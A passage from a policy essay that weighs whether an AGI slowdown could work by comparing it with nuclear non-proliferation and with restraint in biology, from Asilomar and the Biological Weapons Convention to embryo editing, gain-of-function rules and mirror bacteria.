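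That seems right, so the first premise is true only in a fairly weak sense. Determined people can recover the knowledge, but they may need years and an industrial workforce.

### Which parts of AI copy easily

Some parts of the knowledge and equipment behind an AI system are much easier to copy than others. Published methods are among the easiest, because copies of the papers and code are already all over the world.

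Model weights are just as easy to copy once someone has the file. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up about a terabyte, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. The copy works exactly as the original does, and the person who makes it need not understand how the model was trained. Copying a nuclear warhead, by contrast, requires an industry, even for someone who has the plans. But a developer can keep weights private or delete them, which nobody can do with a published paper.

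Engineers at the leading companies also know a great deal that they have not published, and some of it they probably could not write down. They have a feel for which mixture of training data will work, whether a result on a small model will hold up on a large one, and when a training run is starting to go wrong. This knowledge is the closest thing in AI to bomb designers' judgement, and in principle it could fade in the same way.

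The skill of training large AI models would be lost entirely only if the world stopped training large models of any kind for decades, which goes well beyond what most supporters of a slowdown want. Several competing companies employ engineers with this skill, who take it with them when they change jobs. A pause on frontier models would leave most of these engineers working on smaller ones, which requires many of the same skills, much as nuclear power stations keep some bomb-making skills alive. They would lose practice mainly with problems that arise only at the largest scale.

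Chips can't be copied like software. A company that needs 10,000 of them has to buy or make 10,000, and they wear out. The machines that make advanced chips are even harder to reproduce. The Dutch company ASML has so far been the only seller of the machines that print the finest chip patterns, and its engineers and suppliers spent decades learning how to build them. A rival who took one apart would still have to learn how to build it, much as the Soviet team did with Fuchs's diagram. This skill is unlikely to be lost, because phones and ordinary data centres need advanced chips too. But governments can withhold the machines and the chips, so plans for enforcing a slowdown tend to focus on them.

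### When the skill is in a file

MacKenzie and Spinardi assumed that tacit knowledge is held by people, who grow old and need years to train a successor. AI systems that can do research might change that. If a model learned to judge which experiments are worth running, that judgement would be in its weights, even if neither the model nor anyone else could put it into words. A technician could copy it in an afternoon, without the years of apprenticeship that a weapons designer needs. Something similar happened with the polymerase chain reaction, when a machine took over the work of a technician's hands, but here the machine would take over a researcher's judgement too.

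It is hard to tell how much of the skill of AI research has moved from people to models. Anthropic and OpenAI report that their models do a growing share of their research, but a model can do a lot of work while people supply most of the judgement. If models come to supply that judgement, the skill would be easier both to spread and to contain. A company cannot make an engineer who resigns forget what she knows, but it can keep a model's file on an isolated cluster or delete it. But anyone who stole the file would have the equivalent of the whole research team, and could run as many copies as they had chips for.

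Knowledge could also be lost if researchers stopped practising because the models did the work. Their own skill might fade, as it did among the people who had made Fogbank, and deleting the models would then remove knowledge that nobody could quickly rebuild.

### How far the first premise holds

The first premise is largely true of today's models, including the private ones. If every AI company deleted its unreleased models tomorrow, the people who trained them could train similar ones again, as long as they had the chips. Only an indefinite ban would last long enough for that skill to die out. A ten-year slowdown would therefore have to work by withholding weights and chips from people who still knew how to use them.

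The premise supports much less in the case of AGI, because nobody has built it. No team has practical experience of making such a system work to pass on to others. Nor does anyone know for certain that today's methods can produce AGI, whereas every bomb programme after the first knew that a bomb was possible. If today's methods are enough, building AGI still requires compute and engineering skill, which are much harder to copy than a paper. If they are not, it also requires at least one idea that nobody has had yet.

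In both cases, it matters a good deal whether a halt comes before or after someone succeeds. Before then, a government would have to control chips and large training runs, which are expensive and fairly conspicuous. Afterwards, it would also have to guard the file containing the trained model, and a single theft could make it impossible to get every copy back.

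## Did restraint work with nuclear weapons?

People on both sides of the AGI debate cite nuclear weapons more than any other case. Those who think restraint is futile point out that physicists who dreaded the bomb built it anyway. Their opponents reply that eighty years later only nine states have it, though many more could have built it. Both points are true. Nobody stopped the first states from building the bomb, and nearly all the restraint that worked came later, when those states and others tried to keep it from spreading.

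### Szilard's attempt to keep fission secret

The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard tried to restrict knowledge of nuclear chain reactions before any bomb existed. In 1933 he realised that if a nucleus struck by one neutron gave off two, each could strike another nucleus, and the reaction would multiply. In *Scientists with a secret*, the historian Spencer Weart uses private papers and interviews to reconstruct what Szilard did next. Szilard patented the idea and persuaded the British government to keep the patent secret. In 1935 he proposed that physicists in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries share dangerous results only among themselves. Leading British physicists were cool towards him, partly because they suspected he wanted to make money from the patent.

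The discovery of uranium fission in December 1938 made the idea urgent. On 2 February 1939 Szilard, by then in New York, wrote to Frédéric Joliot-Curie in Paris. He warned that fission might release neutrons, that this might make bombs possible, and that he might later send a cable proposing secrecy. Weeks went by without a cable, so the French team published its finding that fission does release neutrons. No one had yet published how many neutrons each fission releases. This number was crucial because a chain reaction needs more than one neutron per fission, since some escape or get absorbed.

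By early April Szilard and his friends had persuaded almost everyone whose cooperation they needed. Enrico Fermi, who had first answered the idea of secrecy with "Nuts!", had reluctantly held back his papers while a senior colleague decided what to do. Two prominent British physicists promised support, Niels Bohr agreed despite his doubts, and a laboratory in Washington agreed to withhold future results. Authors would still send their papers to journals, to establish who had made a discovery first, but the journals would delay printing them.

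Joliot-Curie refused. He believed in open science, and he doubted that everyone would keep to an unprecedented pact that, as far as he knew, only two refugees with little standing had proposed. If others published first, his team might lose funding for its nuclear power research. He had also seen a news report that wrongly implied the Washington laboratory had already announced the French discovery. On 22 April *Nature* printed his team's estimate of three to four neutrons per fission (the true figure is about 2.5). Physicists in Britain and Germany alerted their governments, and Weart credits the paper with setting off official research in both countries, and perhaps in the Soviet Union.

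Two teams made the same discovery within weeks of each other, but this is weaker evidence than it looks that what can be built will be built. Fermi and the French both believed that laboratories everywhere were working on the question. According to Weart, the only group besides the French doing a similar experiment was the one at Columbia University, where Fermi and Szilard worked. A pact between New York and Paris might have gained some months, though probably not years, because others would have thought of the experiment eventually.

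Secrecy did work a year later. In spring 1940 Fermi's group found that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, so it could be used in a reactor, and Fermi agreed under pressure not to publish. German physicists measured carbon themselves, wrongly concluded that it was unsuitable, and turned to heavy water, which they never had enough of. Szilard also persuaded Louis Turner at Princeton to hold back a paper that suggested a route to plutonium. By that summer, the physicist Gregory Breit had persuaded journal editors to send him papers on fission before publication. His committee decided which ones to print, with no government involvement.

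Weart thinks that publishing the carbon result might conceivably have changed the course of the war. This may be an overstatement, since the German army concluded in 1942 that no bomb would be ready in time and never funded an effort on the American scale. Either way, Breit's committee slowed Germany without slowing the United States. Szilard had even helped persuade the American government to take up fission research. The physicists withheld their results to get the bomb before Germany, so their restraint is not an example of scientists agreeing not to develop a weapon.

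### Why the Manhattan Project carried on

Many scientists joined the Manhattan Project, the American programme to build an atomic bomb, because they feared Germany would build one first. In November 1944 American investigators found papers in Strasbourg showing that the Germans were far from building one. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish-born physicist who had come to Los Alamos with the British team, left the following month. Historians usually describe him as the only scientist who quit the project for reasons of conscience. The project continued after Germany surrendered in May 1945, and its scientists tested a bomb in July.

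Rotblat later recalled asking his colleagues why they stayed once the fear of a German bomb had gone. Most often, they said they were curious to see whether the bomb would work before they argued about its use. Others hoped to save American lives by ending the war with Japan quickly, and some worried about their careers. He also remembered General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, saying at a dinner in March 1944 that its real purpose was to subdue the Soviets.

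Szilard's last attempt was a petition in July 1945 that asked President Truman to weigh the moral questions before using the bomb. According to the Nuclear Museum, it gained little support outside the project's sites in Chicago and Oak Ridge, and Groves and the military did all they could to keep it from reaching Truman. Edward Teller decided not to help after Oppenheimer told him that scientists had no business meddling in politics.

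Rotblat was the only physicist on a staff of thousands to leave for moral reasons. His leaving might have had more effect if several senior people had gone with him, but nobody organised that, and he had agreed not to tell his colleagues why he was going. A company that builds AGI only because a rival is racing might find it just as hard to stop if the rival dropped out.

### The Baruch Plan

Governments first negotiated seriously over the bomb in 1946, when only the United States had it. The American proposal grew out of a report that Oppenheimer helped write. He and his colleagues thought that inspection alone would fail, because a country could run mines and enrichment plants legally and then switch to making bombs. They proposed that an international authority own the mines and run the dangerous plants, which would be spread among many countries. If a government seized the plants on its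 territory, the others would have clear warning, and they would have plants on their own territory.

Bernard Baruch, the financier who presented the plan to the United Nations, added penalties that no country could veto. The United States would give up its bombs only after the system of control was working.

The Soviet Union objected to this order of events. It would have had to open its territory to foreign inspectors and hand over its uranium while the Americans still had bombs and knew how to make more. The United States and its friends had a majority at the United Nations, so Soviet leaders expected the authority to do what Washington wanted. They proposed instead that states first ban the bomb and destroy existing ones within three months, then work out controls. The Americans rejected that because they would have given up their monopoly for a promise they could not check. A United Nations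 commission approved Baruch's plan in December by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan went no further.

Probably neither government would have accepted even a better plan. Stalin had ordered an all-out bomb programme in August 1945, and the Americans tested two bombs in the Pacific during the talks. But even two more trusting governments would have faced the problem of sequence, because whichever side moved first would have been exposed until the other followed. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949.

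### Kennedy's forecast

By 1963 Britain and France had the bomb too, and most experts expected many more countries to get it. At a news conference on 21 March, John F. Kennedy said he was "haunted" by the feeling that there might be ten nuclear powers by 1970 and 15 or 20 by 1975 (The American Presidency Project, *The President's News Conference*, 1963). He added that a president in the 1970s might face a world in which "15 or 20 or 25 nations may have these weapons".

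The actual number of nuclear-armed states was about six in 1970. It is now nine, according to SIPRI's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026): the United States, Russia, Britain, France, China, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea. Kennedy made his forecast when asked whether he still hoped for a ban on nuclear tests, and he qualified it with "unless we are successful". He was describing a world without arms control to argue for arms control, though people often cite his forecast as a failed prediction.

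The number of abandoned programmes also seems to support the view that restraint worked. Bleek (2017) found in *When Did (and Didn't) States Proliferate?* that 31 countries had at least explored a nuclear weapons programme, 17 had launched one, and ten had acquired weapons they could deliver. Maas reports in a survey for Verfassungsblog that states undertook or considered about 31 to 38 programmes and abandoned most of them.

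The comparison depends heavily, though, on whether one counts from the first exploration or from the launch of a programme. By Bleek's figures, about two-thirds of the countries that explored building the bomb never got it, but ten of the 17 that launched a programme did. (Another summary of the same paper gives 16 launched programmes.) Some of the explorations were little more than a study by a few officials. Most of the restraint happened before countries had committed much money or many careers to the bomb, and most that seriously tried to build it succeeded.

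### What held the other countries back

Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which came into force in 1970, countries without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and keep the right to peaceful nuclear energy. In return, the five states that had tested a bomb before 1967 promise to pursue disarmament. According to the United Nations' *Eleventh NPT Review Conference* (2026), 191 states are parties to the treaty.

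Inspectors can check that promise only because a bomb needs material that is hard to make. Natural uranium will not explode, so a country has to enrich it, which takes a large plant, or make plutonium in a reactor and separate it chemically. The International Atomic Energy Agency measures these materials at declared sites, compares the amounts with the operator's records, and installs seals and cameras. It treats eight kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for a first bomb. These inspections can miss undeclared sites. Before the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq ran a secret weapons programme while inspectors were visiting its declared facilities, which led the agency to seek wider powers.

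Detection matters mainly because other governments can act on it. *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* explains why countries with civil nuclear power have not built bombs more often, even though it gives them useful skills. A civil programme makes a secret weapons programme more likely to attract attention and gives the country more to lose from sanctions, for example if it depends on foreign fuel. The article calls the old fear that nuclear energy would spread the bomb a partly "self-defeating prophecy", because people who held that fear set up controls that helped to prevent the spread.

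For American allies, the threat of losing protection probably mattered more than inspectors did. South Korea had a secret programme in the 1970s and gave it up after the United States threatened to reconsider the alliance. Taiwan stopped twice under American pressure, the second time after a senior scientist in the programme passed information to the CIA. West Germany and Japan could both have built a bomb but relied on American nuclear protection instead.

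But American protection cannot explain every case. Neutral Sweden studied building a bomb for years but gave up the idea in the 1960s, when it was competing with conventional forces for money and many voters, including an influential women's movement in the governing party, found it abhorrent. Moral objections probably mattered more in Sweden than anywhere else, though Swedish officials also expected some American help in a war. Argentina and Brazil gave up their nuclear rivalry after civilian governments replaced military ones, and then agreed to inspect each other's nuclear facilities.

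South Africa went furthest, dismantling six finished warheads. An essay on the history site Bunk dates that decision to 1989, and the country joined the treaty in 1991. The government no longer feared a Soviet-backed attack, since Cuban troops were leaving Angola, and it wanted to end the country's isolation. It may also have been reluctant to leave the bomb to the black majority government that was likely to follow. Inspectors confirmed the disarmament afterwards but did not cause it. Ritchie writes that no established nuclear-armed state has yet disarmed, although South Africa comes close. Its arsenal was small, and it kept the enriched uranium.

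The Bunk essay also describes how Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine gave up the Soviet weapons left on their territory in return for economic help and promises about their security. Moscow still controlled the launch codes, so keeping the weapons would have been expensive and would not have provided a usable deterrent for some time. Russia's invasions of Ukraine have since made such promises much less attractive to other countries.

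### How North Korea got the bomb

North Korea is the clearest failure, because it built its bomb after promising not to. It joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985 but did not accept inspections until 1992. Inspectors soon found that it had separated more plutonium than it had declared. In a 1994 deal with the United States, North Korea froze its plutonium production in return for fuel oil and a promise of two power reactors that would be harder to use for weapons. The freeze lasted until 2002, when the deal collapsed after American officials accused North Korea of secretly working on uranium enrichment. North Korea left the treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006.

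Inspections exposed North Korea's false declaration, but enforcement failed. North Korea was already poor and isolated, so sanctions could take little from its rulers, and China did not want the regime to collapse. An attack would have put Seoul at great risk because the city is within range of North Korean artillery. SIPRI estimates that North Korea now has around 60 warheads.

The 1994 deal delayed the plutonium programme, perhaps by most of a decade. The value of that delay depends on what governments could have done with the time, and they did not reach a lasting settlement.

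### Test bans and weapons nobody built

The test ban that Kennedy wanted came a few months after his forecast, but it prohibited nuclear explosions only in the atmosphere, in space and under water. More than 90 governments had signed it by 12 September 1963, as Kennedy noted in a later press conference transcribed by The American Presidency Project. Public fear of radioactive fallout did much to bring about the ban, and the great powers did not have to give up very much. Kennedy said in August that the United States would go on testing underground, according to Real Time 1960s, which republishes news from the period. The United States carried out more tests after the treaty than before it.

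In March the two sides had been stuck on how many inspections to allow each year. The Americans wanted seven and the Soviets offered three. They got around this by leaving underground tests out of the ban. Only those tests needed inspections, because other countries could detect the rest from a distance. A treaty banning all tests followed in 1996 but has never come into force. Even a complete ban would not reliably stop a country from building its first bomb, since South Africa built six without a confirmed test. A ban would do more to hold back advanced designs, which depend on testing.

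Maas lists several nuclear weapons that states planned but never built. One was a cruise missile powered by a nuclear ramjet, which would heat incoming air with an unshielded reactor and let the missile fly for a very long time. American engineers ran the engine successfully on the ground, but the government cancelled the project in 1964. Maas attributes restraint over such weapons to concerns about risk and to treaty commitments. Safety certainly mattered, since nobody could find a good place to test a flying reactor, but by then ballistic missiles could also do the job faster and more cheaply.

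Russia has also revived the idea. According to SIPRI, Russia claims that its nuclear-powered cruise missile, Burevestnik, flew more than 14,000 kilometres in 2025 after several failures. If the claim is true, the American decision delayed this kind of weapon by about sixty years but did not prevent it.

Teller's 10-gigaton bomb has never been built. It would have been 200 times as powerful as the largest bomb anyone has exploded, and it was probably feasible. But it would have been extremely difficult to deliver, and its effects would have spread far beyond any target, possibly to the country that used it. Military planners wanted smaller warheads that they could aim accurately. This is good evidence that people do not build everything they can, but fairly weak evidence that they can resist building something they badly want.

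### Did the treaty fail or succeed?

The Washington Free Beacon's *The Perils of Pausing AI* takes a pessimistic view of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The article argues that the world had five recognised nuclear states when countries ratified the treaty, and that four more have since acquired the bomb. It credits American power with holding back the rest, because most allies did not build weapons, believing that the United States would defend them. This view assumes that about as many states would have nuclear weapons today without the treaty.

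The count is slightly unfair because, according to the Bunk essay, Israel secretly built its bomb in 1967, before the treaty existed. The number of nuclear-armed states has therefore gone from six to nine since the treaty. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined. Of the more than 180 countries that joined as non-nuclear states, only North Korea has built a bomb. That record is impressive, but it partly reflects selection, since a government determined to have the bomb had good reason to stay out.

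On the optimistic reading, the treaty and the effort around it prevented a wave of new nuclear states. According to the Bunk essay, after India's test in 1974 the CIA thought ten other countries had the potential and the incentives to follow. Only Pakistan, South Africa and North Korea did. This reading assumes that most of those ten would have gone ahead without the treaty. But intelligence analysts may have overestimated how many governments wanted the bomb, which is expensive, makes neighbours nervous and invites attack before it is ready.

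Neither counterfactual is very plausible in its pure form. American guarantees are a good explanation for why Japan and West Germany did not build the bomb, but not for why Sweden and Argentina did not. The treaty by itself would not have stopped South Korea, which was still exploring the bomb when it ratified in 1975. But it gave governments an agreed rule to enforce and inspectors a right to enter, which made pressure easier to organise. The treaty probably helped a good deal by making other tools work better, and would probably have done rather little without them.

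That also makes it vulnerable when the other tools weaken. The last treaty limiting American and Russian arsenals expired in February 2026. In May, members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty failed to agree on a final document for the third review conference in a row. According to the Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026), the United States insisted on criticism of Iran, while Iran objected that the draft no longer condemned American and Israeli attacks on its inspected nuclear sites. Euronews' *Iran MPs debate possible shift in nuclear doctrine and exit from NPT* (2026) reported that Iranian members of parliament were debating in November whether to leave the treaty. The foreign ministry's spokesman has said that the ministry has received no decision to leave and that Iran still considers itself bound, according to Fakti.bg's *Iran Has Not Decided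 to Withdraw from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty*.

### The first bomb and the tenth

The second premise is false if it means that every state able to build a powerful weapon will do so, because Canada, Germany and Japan have been able to build nuclear weapons for decades and have not. But Bostrom's version is about what humanity as a whole can do, and humanity has had the bomb since 1945. Limiting nuclear weapons to nine states does not show that people could have prevented them from being built at all.

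How much this matters for AGI depends on which danger one fears. If the danger is misuse, non-proliferation is an encouraging precedent, because a world in which a few closely watched organisations have AGI is much safer than one in which hundreds do. Limiting the number of later systems would come too late if developers lost control of the first sufficiently capable one. Someone worried about concentrated power might find the precedent alarming, because the treaty let five states keep their weapons while the other members gave up the right to acquire them, and the five have still not disarmed.

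Non-proliferation also relied on states that already had the bomb. They had the strongest interest in keeping others from getting it, and they could offer protection to countries that did not build their own. To prevent the first AGI, governments would have to persuade or compel the leading developers to hold back, which would be much like trying to stop the Manhattan Project in 1943.

Hardly anyone tried to stop the Manhattan Project, so its completion is limited evidence that such an attempt must fail. The project was secret and the United States was at war. In 1944 Bohr urged Churchill and Roosevelt to approach the Soviet Union about international control before the bomb was ready, but the two leaders rejected the idea and agreed that he should be watched. Most members of Congress voted money for the project without knowing what it was for. AGI companies announce what they are trying to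 build, which gives opponents an opportunity to object that almost nobody had in 1944.

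## Did restraint work in biology?

Biologists have several times seen a dangerous line of work coming and argued about it in public while there was still time to hold back, an opportunity that opponents of the atomic bomb lacked. But biology has no equivalent of enriched uranium for inspectors to track. Biologists need only a few rooms to edit embryos or alter a virus, so restraint has relied mostly on funders, the law and scientists' opinions of one another.

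### Recombinant DNA and the Asilomar conference

Recombinant DNA is DNA that scientists make by joining pieces from different organisms. In 1973 John Morrow and his colleagues put frog DNA into bacteria, which copied it as they multiplied. According to *Asilomar, Gene Cloning’s Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (2025), the experiment encouraged entrepreneurs but also made scientists worry that genes for cancer or drug resistance might escape from the laboratory.

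In April 1974 the Stanford biochemist Paul Berg met a small group of colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and in July they published a letter in *Science*. They asked scientists everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment: giving bacteria new toxins or new resistance to antibiotics, and inserting DNA from animal viruses. Szilard, by contrast, had asked physicists only to withhold their results. Many scientists protested, but according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, everyone observed the moratorium.

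The moratorium on some recombinant DNA experiments lasted about seven months. In February 1975 some 150 scientists, along with lawyers and journalists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California and agreed to resume most of the work under precautions that grew stricter with the apparent risk, from good practice at an ordinary bench to a sealed laboratory with airlocks and filtered air. They also wanted researchers to use weakened bacteria that could not survive outside the laboratory, and they left a few experiments off limits. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder, issued guidelines on this model in 1976, as the Embryo Project Encyclopedia records, and relaxed them over the following years as the feared accidents did not happen. NIH's *Request for Comment* (August 2026) proposed replacing the guidelines after nearly fifty years.

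The moratorium was fairly easy to keep. Few laboratories could do the experiments, most of them depended on the same funders, and nobody had to give up the work for good. The rules that followed hindered research rather more. In 1978 a Harvard team that wanted to clone the human insulin gene had to fly to a British military laboratory to find strict enough containment, and the attempt failed because its samples were contaminated. Genentech, a new company, made its insulin gene from chemicals instead of human DNA, so the strictest rules did not apply, and it succeeded first. The rules were also broken at least once, in 1977, when a San Francisco laboratory cloned a rat insulin gene using bacterial DNA that NIH had not yet approved for the purpose.

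Critics object that the scientists regulated themselves. The Scientist's *Reconsidering Asilomar* describes the participants as an "elite group", and many of them wanted to do the experiments they were judging. Some institutions also had money at stake. Stanford applied for a patent on the basic technique in November 1974, during the moratorium. The organisers limited the meeting to laboratory safety, leaving out the ethics of altering human genes and the use of the technique in weapons. That probably made agreement possible in under four days, but it meant that nobody outside the field had much say. In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, halted some of the work at Harvard and asked a panel of residents to study it. The panel let the research go ahead with a few extra precautions, so wider consultation would not necessarily have led to a ban.

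Asilomar's decision to leave out weapons looks worse in hindsight, because Soviet scientists attended while their government was building up a secret programme to use genetic engineering in weapons.

### The Biological Weapons Convention

President Nixon renounced biological weapons in 1969, without waiting for the Soviet Union, and ordered the destruction of the American stockpile. The Biological Weapons Convention followed in 1972 and came into force in 1975. Its members promise not to develop, produce or stockpile germs and toxins that have no peaceful justification, but they did not agree to any inspections. A government that suspects another of cheating can complain to the United Nations Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

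The Soviet Union signed the treaty and within about two years set up Biopreparat, an organisation that passed as a civilian drug and vaccine business. The whole weapons programme came to employ tens of thousands of people, who worked on diseases including anthrax, plague and smallpox. In 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat, and some Western scientists found this plausible. Vladimir Pasechnik, a senior Biopreparat scientist, defected to Britain in 1989 and described the programme, and Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that it had existed.

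Secrecy therefore protected a very large programme for more than fifteen years. It is hard to say how much inspections would have helped. The tanks that grow bacteria for a vaccine can also grow them for a weapon, and a government can destroy a culture before inspectors arrive. Negotiators spent years on an inspection system, but the United States rejected their draft in 2001, arguing that it would miss cheats and expose commercial secrets. Even so, a programme as large as the Soviet one would have been much harder to disguise from inspectors with a right of entry.

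Most members of the Biological Weapons Convention appear to have kept their promise. They probably gave up little, because germs are slow and unpredictable weapons, and the United States already had nuclear ones. But the Soviet Union also had nuclear weapons, and it still wanted biological ones. Some of its officials apparently assumed that Nixon's renunciation was a trick and that the Americans were cheating as well. Inspections might have eased that suspicion and caught violators.

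### Human cloning

In 1997 Scottish researchers announced that they had cloned an adult sheep. They had put the nucleus of an udder cell into an egg without a nucleus of its own, and after 277 attempts they had one living lamb, Dolly. The same method might produce a cloned child, and many governments quickly moved to prevent it. Britain made it a crime in 2001 to place a cloned human embryo in a woman, and dozens of other countries have similar bans. The United States has no federal ban, but several states prohibit it and the Food and Drug Administration claims the power to block it.

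France and Germany proposed a treaty against cloning babies in 2001, and hardly any government disagreed with the aim. The talks failed because the United States and its supporters wanted the treaty to ban cloning embryos for medical research too, which Britain and others would not accept. In 2005 the UN General Assembly adopted a non-binding declaration instead, by 84 votes to 34 with 37 abstentions.

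Nobody has credibly shown that they cloned a human in the nearly thirty years since Dolly the sheep. A company called Clonaid claimed in 2002 that a cloned baby had been born but never offered proof. Meanwhile, a team in Oregon obtained stem cells from cloned human embryos in 2013, and Chinese researchers announced in 2018 that they had cloned two macaque monkeys, after placing 79 embryos in 21 surrogate mothers. A clinic could probably clone a person now if it were willing to accept many miscarriages and perhaps some very sick babies.

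This refusal has lasted without a treaty or inspectors. People have given up very little by it, since infertile couples have other ways to have children and countries that want research on cloned embryos can permit it. Barnett and colleagues have a point when they call cloning an exception because it gives nobody a quick advantage. The case shows that people can forgo a feasible technology for decades, but very few people wanted this one.

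### Editing genes that children inherit

There is more demand for heritable genome editing, which changes an embryo's DNA in a way that the future child can pass on. The gene-editing tool CRISPR made this practical in the 2010s. At an international summit in 2015, the organisers said it would be irresponsible to try it in a pregnancy until the safety questions were answered and society broadly agreed to it.

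He Jiankui, a Chinese scientist, created gene-edited babies anyway. In November 2018 he announced the birth of twin girls, and a third child was born later. He had tried to disable the gene for a protein that HIV uses to enter cells. The fathers had HIV, but clinics can already prevent a father from infecting his child by washing the sperm, so the editing exposed the children to a risk of harmful mutations for little benefit. He worked largely in secret and, according to a Chinese court, used forged ethics documents. A few foreign scientists knew of his plans, and some tried to talk him out of them, but none made them public.

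A court sentenced He Jiankui, whose experiment produced gene-edited babies, to three years in prison. There were calls around the world for a moratorium, and the World Health Organization described such editing as irresponsible, according to Origo's *Jön az à la carte-bébik kora* (2026). In 2019, one group of prominent scientists proposed that governments allow no such births for a fixed period, perhaps five years, and then decide case by case. Governments never adopted a global moratorium, but nobody has confirmed another such birth since He's experiment.

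Companies are now trying to reopen the question of embryo editing. Undark's *The Push for Artificial Inheritance* names three startups that were considering it in 2025: Bootstrap Bio, Manhattan Genomics and Preventive. Manhattan Genomics shut down in March 2026 after a conflict between its founders, and one of them, Cathy Tie, started Origin Genomics. According to Origo, Preventive has raised about $30 million, partly from technology executives including OpenAI's Sam Altman.

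In the United States, Congress forbids the FDA to even consider an experiment that would create a baby from an edited embryo. Tie told NPR that she hopes to produce enough safety data to change that (*This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe*, 2026). For now, her company tests its gene editors on stem cells from donated embryos.

The ban could hurt people like Nicole Ezra, one of the donors. She inherited a mutation that causes growths in the bowel, which can turn into cancer, and surgeons removed most of her large intestine when she was 13. She and her husband, who have also invested in Origin, went through several rounds of IVF to find an embryo without the mutation. They found one, but she miscarried. On average, half of her embryos should be free of the mutation, so screening can work for couples like them, but only if they produce enough embryos. Editing might give such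 couples more chances.

The biologist Robin Lovell-Badge worries that companies like Origin will rush, make a mistake and set the field back. Fyodor Urnov, who studies gene editing at Berkeley, thinks such companies really want to improve babies rather than prevent disease. Tie denies this. The bioethicist R. Alta Charo told NPR she fears clinics will open wherever the rules are loosest.

That fear seems reasonable. One man broke the norm in 2018 and nobody is known to have followed him, but much of the objection was that the technique was unsafe. NPR reports that newer editing methods are more accurate, though most scientists still consider any attempt premature. If people refuse to use the technique mainly because it is unsafe, their restraint will weaken as it improves, unless they also object to the use itself.

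### Gain-of-function research

In gain-of-function research, scientists give a virus or other microbe new abilities, often to learn how it might become more dangerous in nature. In 2011 two teams reported that they had altered bird flu so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. Flu researchers agreed in January 2012 to pause such work for 60 days, but the pause lasted about a year.

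The American government imposed its own pause in October 2014, after a series of accidents at federal laboratories. It stopped funding experiments that might make influenza, SARS or MERS more dangerous in mammals. This affected 21 projects, but NIH later exempted ten. The pause ended in December 2017, when the government began sending the riskiest proposals to a panel that weighed their benefits against their dangers. Laboratories in other countries, or with private money, were free to continue throughout.

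The COVID-19 pandemic made the issue much more political, because some people suspect that the virus came from a laboratory. In May 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to suspend funding for dangerous gain-of-function research. A permanent policy, the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), followed in July 2026. It prohibits federal funding for experiments that could cause serious harm to society by, for example, making a microbe spread more easily, helping it evade a vaccine, or bringing back an extinct microbe. An independent body must review any project that might have such a result. A researcher or institution that breaks the rules can lose federal life-science funding for up to five years.

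The older American policies relied mainly on lists of microbes and experiments, as Mondaq's *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research* explains, while the new one depends on what an experiment could produce. This closes some gaps but makes it harder to tell which experiments are covered. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has long wanted tighter control, thinks the policy could be too loose or too strict, according to Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026). Gigi Gronvall, an immunologist at Johns Hopkins, expects it to discourage infectious disease research in general.

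Agencies had suspended 40 projects under the 2025 order, and about half of them concerned tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is usually treatable. Huxiu reported in September that those projects remained suspended after the new policy came out. Suspending tuberculosis research looks like a poor match for a policy meant to prevent pandemics. Other experts said in Infection Control Today's *Experts Question New Gain-of-Function Policy* (2026) that the limits could leave the country less prepared for outbreaks. The benefit is much harder to measure, because nobody can count the accidents that did not happen.

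The ban also has a large gap. Stopping all such research in the United States would take a new law, according to one of the ban's own footnotes. A university that receives federal money must report dangerous work that others pay for, but a laboratory with no federal money is only "strongly encouraged" to follow similar procedures.

### Mirror bacteria

The case of mirror bacteria comes closest to stopping a technology before it exists. Many of life's molecules could come in two mirror-image forms, like a left and a right hand, but living things almost always use only one. Proteins are made of left-handed amino acids, for example, while the sugars in DNA are right-handed. A mirror bacterium would be made of the opposite forms.

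Chemists have made mirror molecules for decades, and these are useful because the body is slow to break them down. Some biologists wanted to build a whole mirror cell. Most who had thought about it assumed it would be harmless because it would hardly interact with ordinary life. In December 2024 a group of scientists, including several who had wanted to build one, argued in *Science* that this lack of interaction would make it dangerous. Immune systems recognise microbes largely by the shape of their molecules, so they might not respond to a mirror bacterium. The viruses and predators that keep ordinary bacteria in check might not affect it either, and most antibiotics would probably fail. It could use fewer nutrients, but the group thought a sufficiently robust one might still spread widely and kill people, animals and plants.

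The group published a 299-page technical report with the article and estimated that mirror bacteria were at least a decade away, according to The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it*. The group advised scientists never to make the bacteria, however secure the laboratory, according to the essay *biological risk from the mirror world*. The risks are extrapolations from known biology, and nobody can confirm them fully without making the organism.

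Funders responded unusually quickly. The Alfred P. Sloan Foundation and Renaissance Philanthropy said they would not fund work aimed at creating mirror organisms, according to ECOticias. UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a precautionary worldwide moratorium. The American policy of July 2026 classifies the creation of mirror organisms as dangerous gain-of-function research, so federal agencies may not fund it. But no binding international ban exists, and Huxiu reports that scientists disagree about whether there should be one.

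The scientists who issued the warning did not believe that anyone was still trying to make mirror bacteria, according to The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror*. But in *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*, written for the research organisation RAND, Kalra, Crawford and colleagues (2026) note that some laboratories have stated the goal of building a mirror cell. They expect that some scientists might still pursue it, perhaps because they doubt the danger or think they can contain it. They advise the United States to promise not to develop mirror life even if it suspects that others are doing so. A mirror bacterium could be catastrophic whoever made it, so building one in response to a rival would add to the danger. They also want early cooperation with China and as little secrecy as possible.

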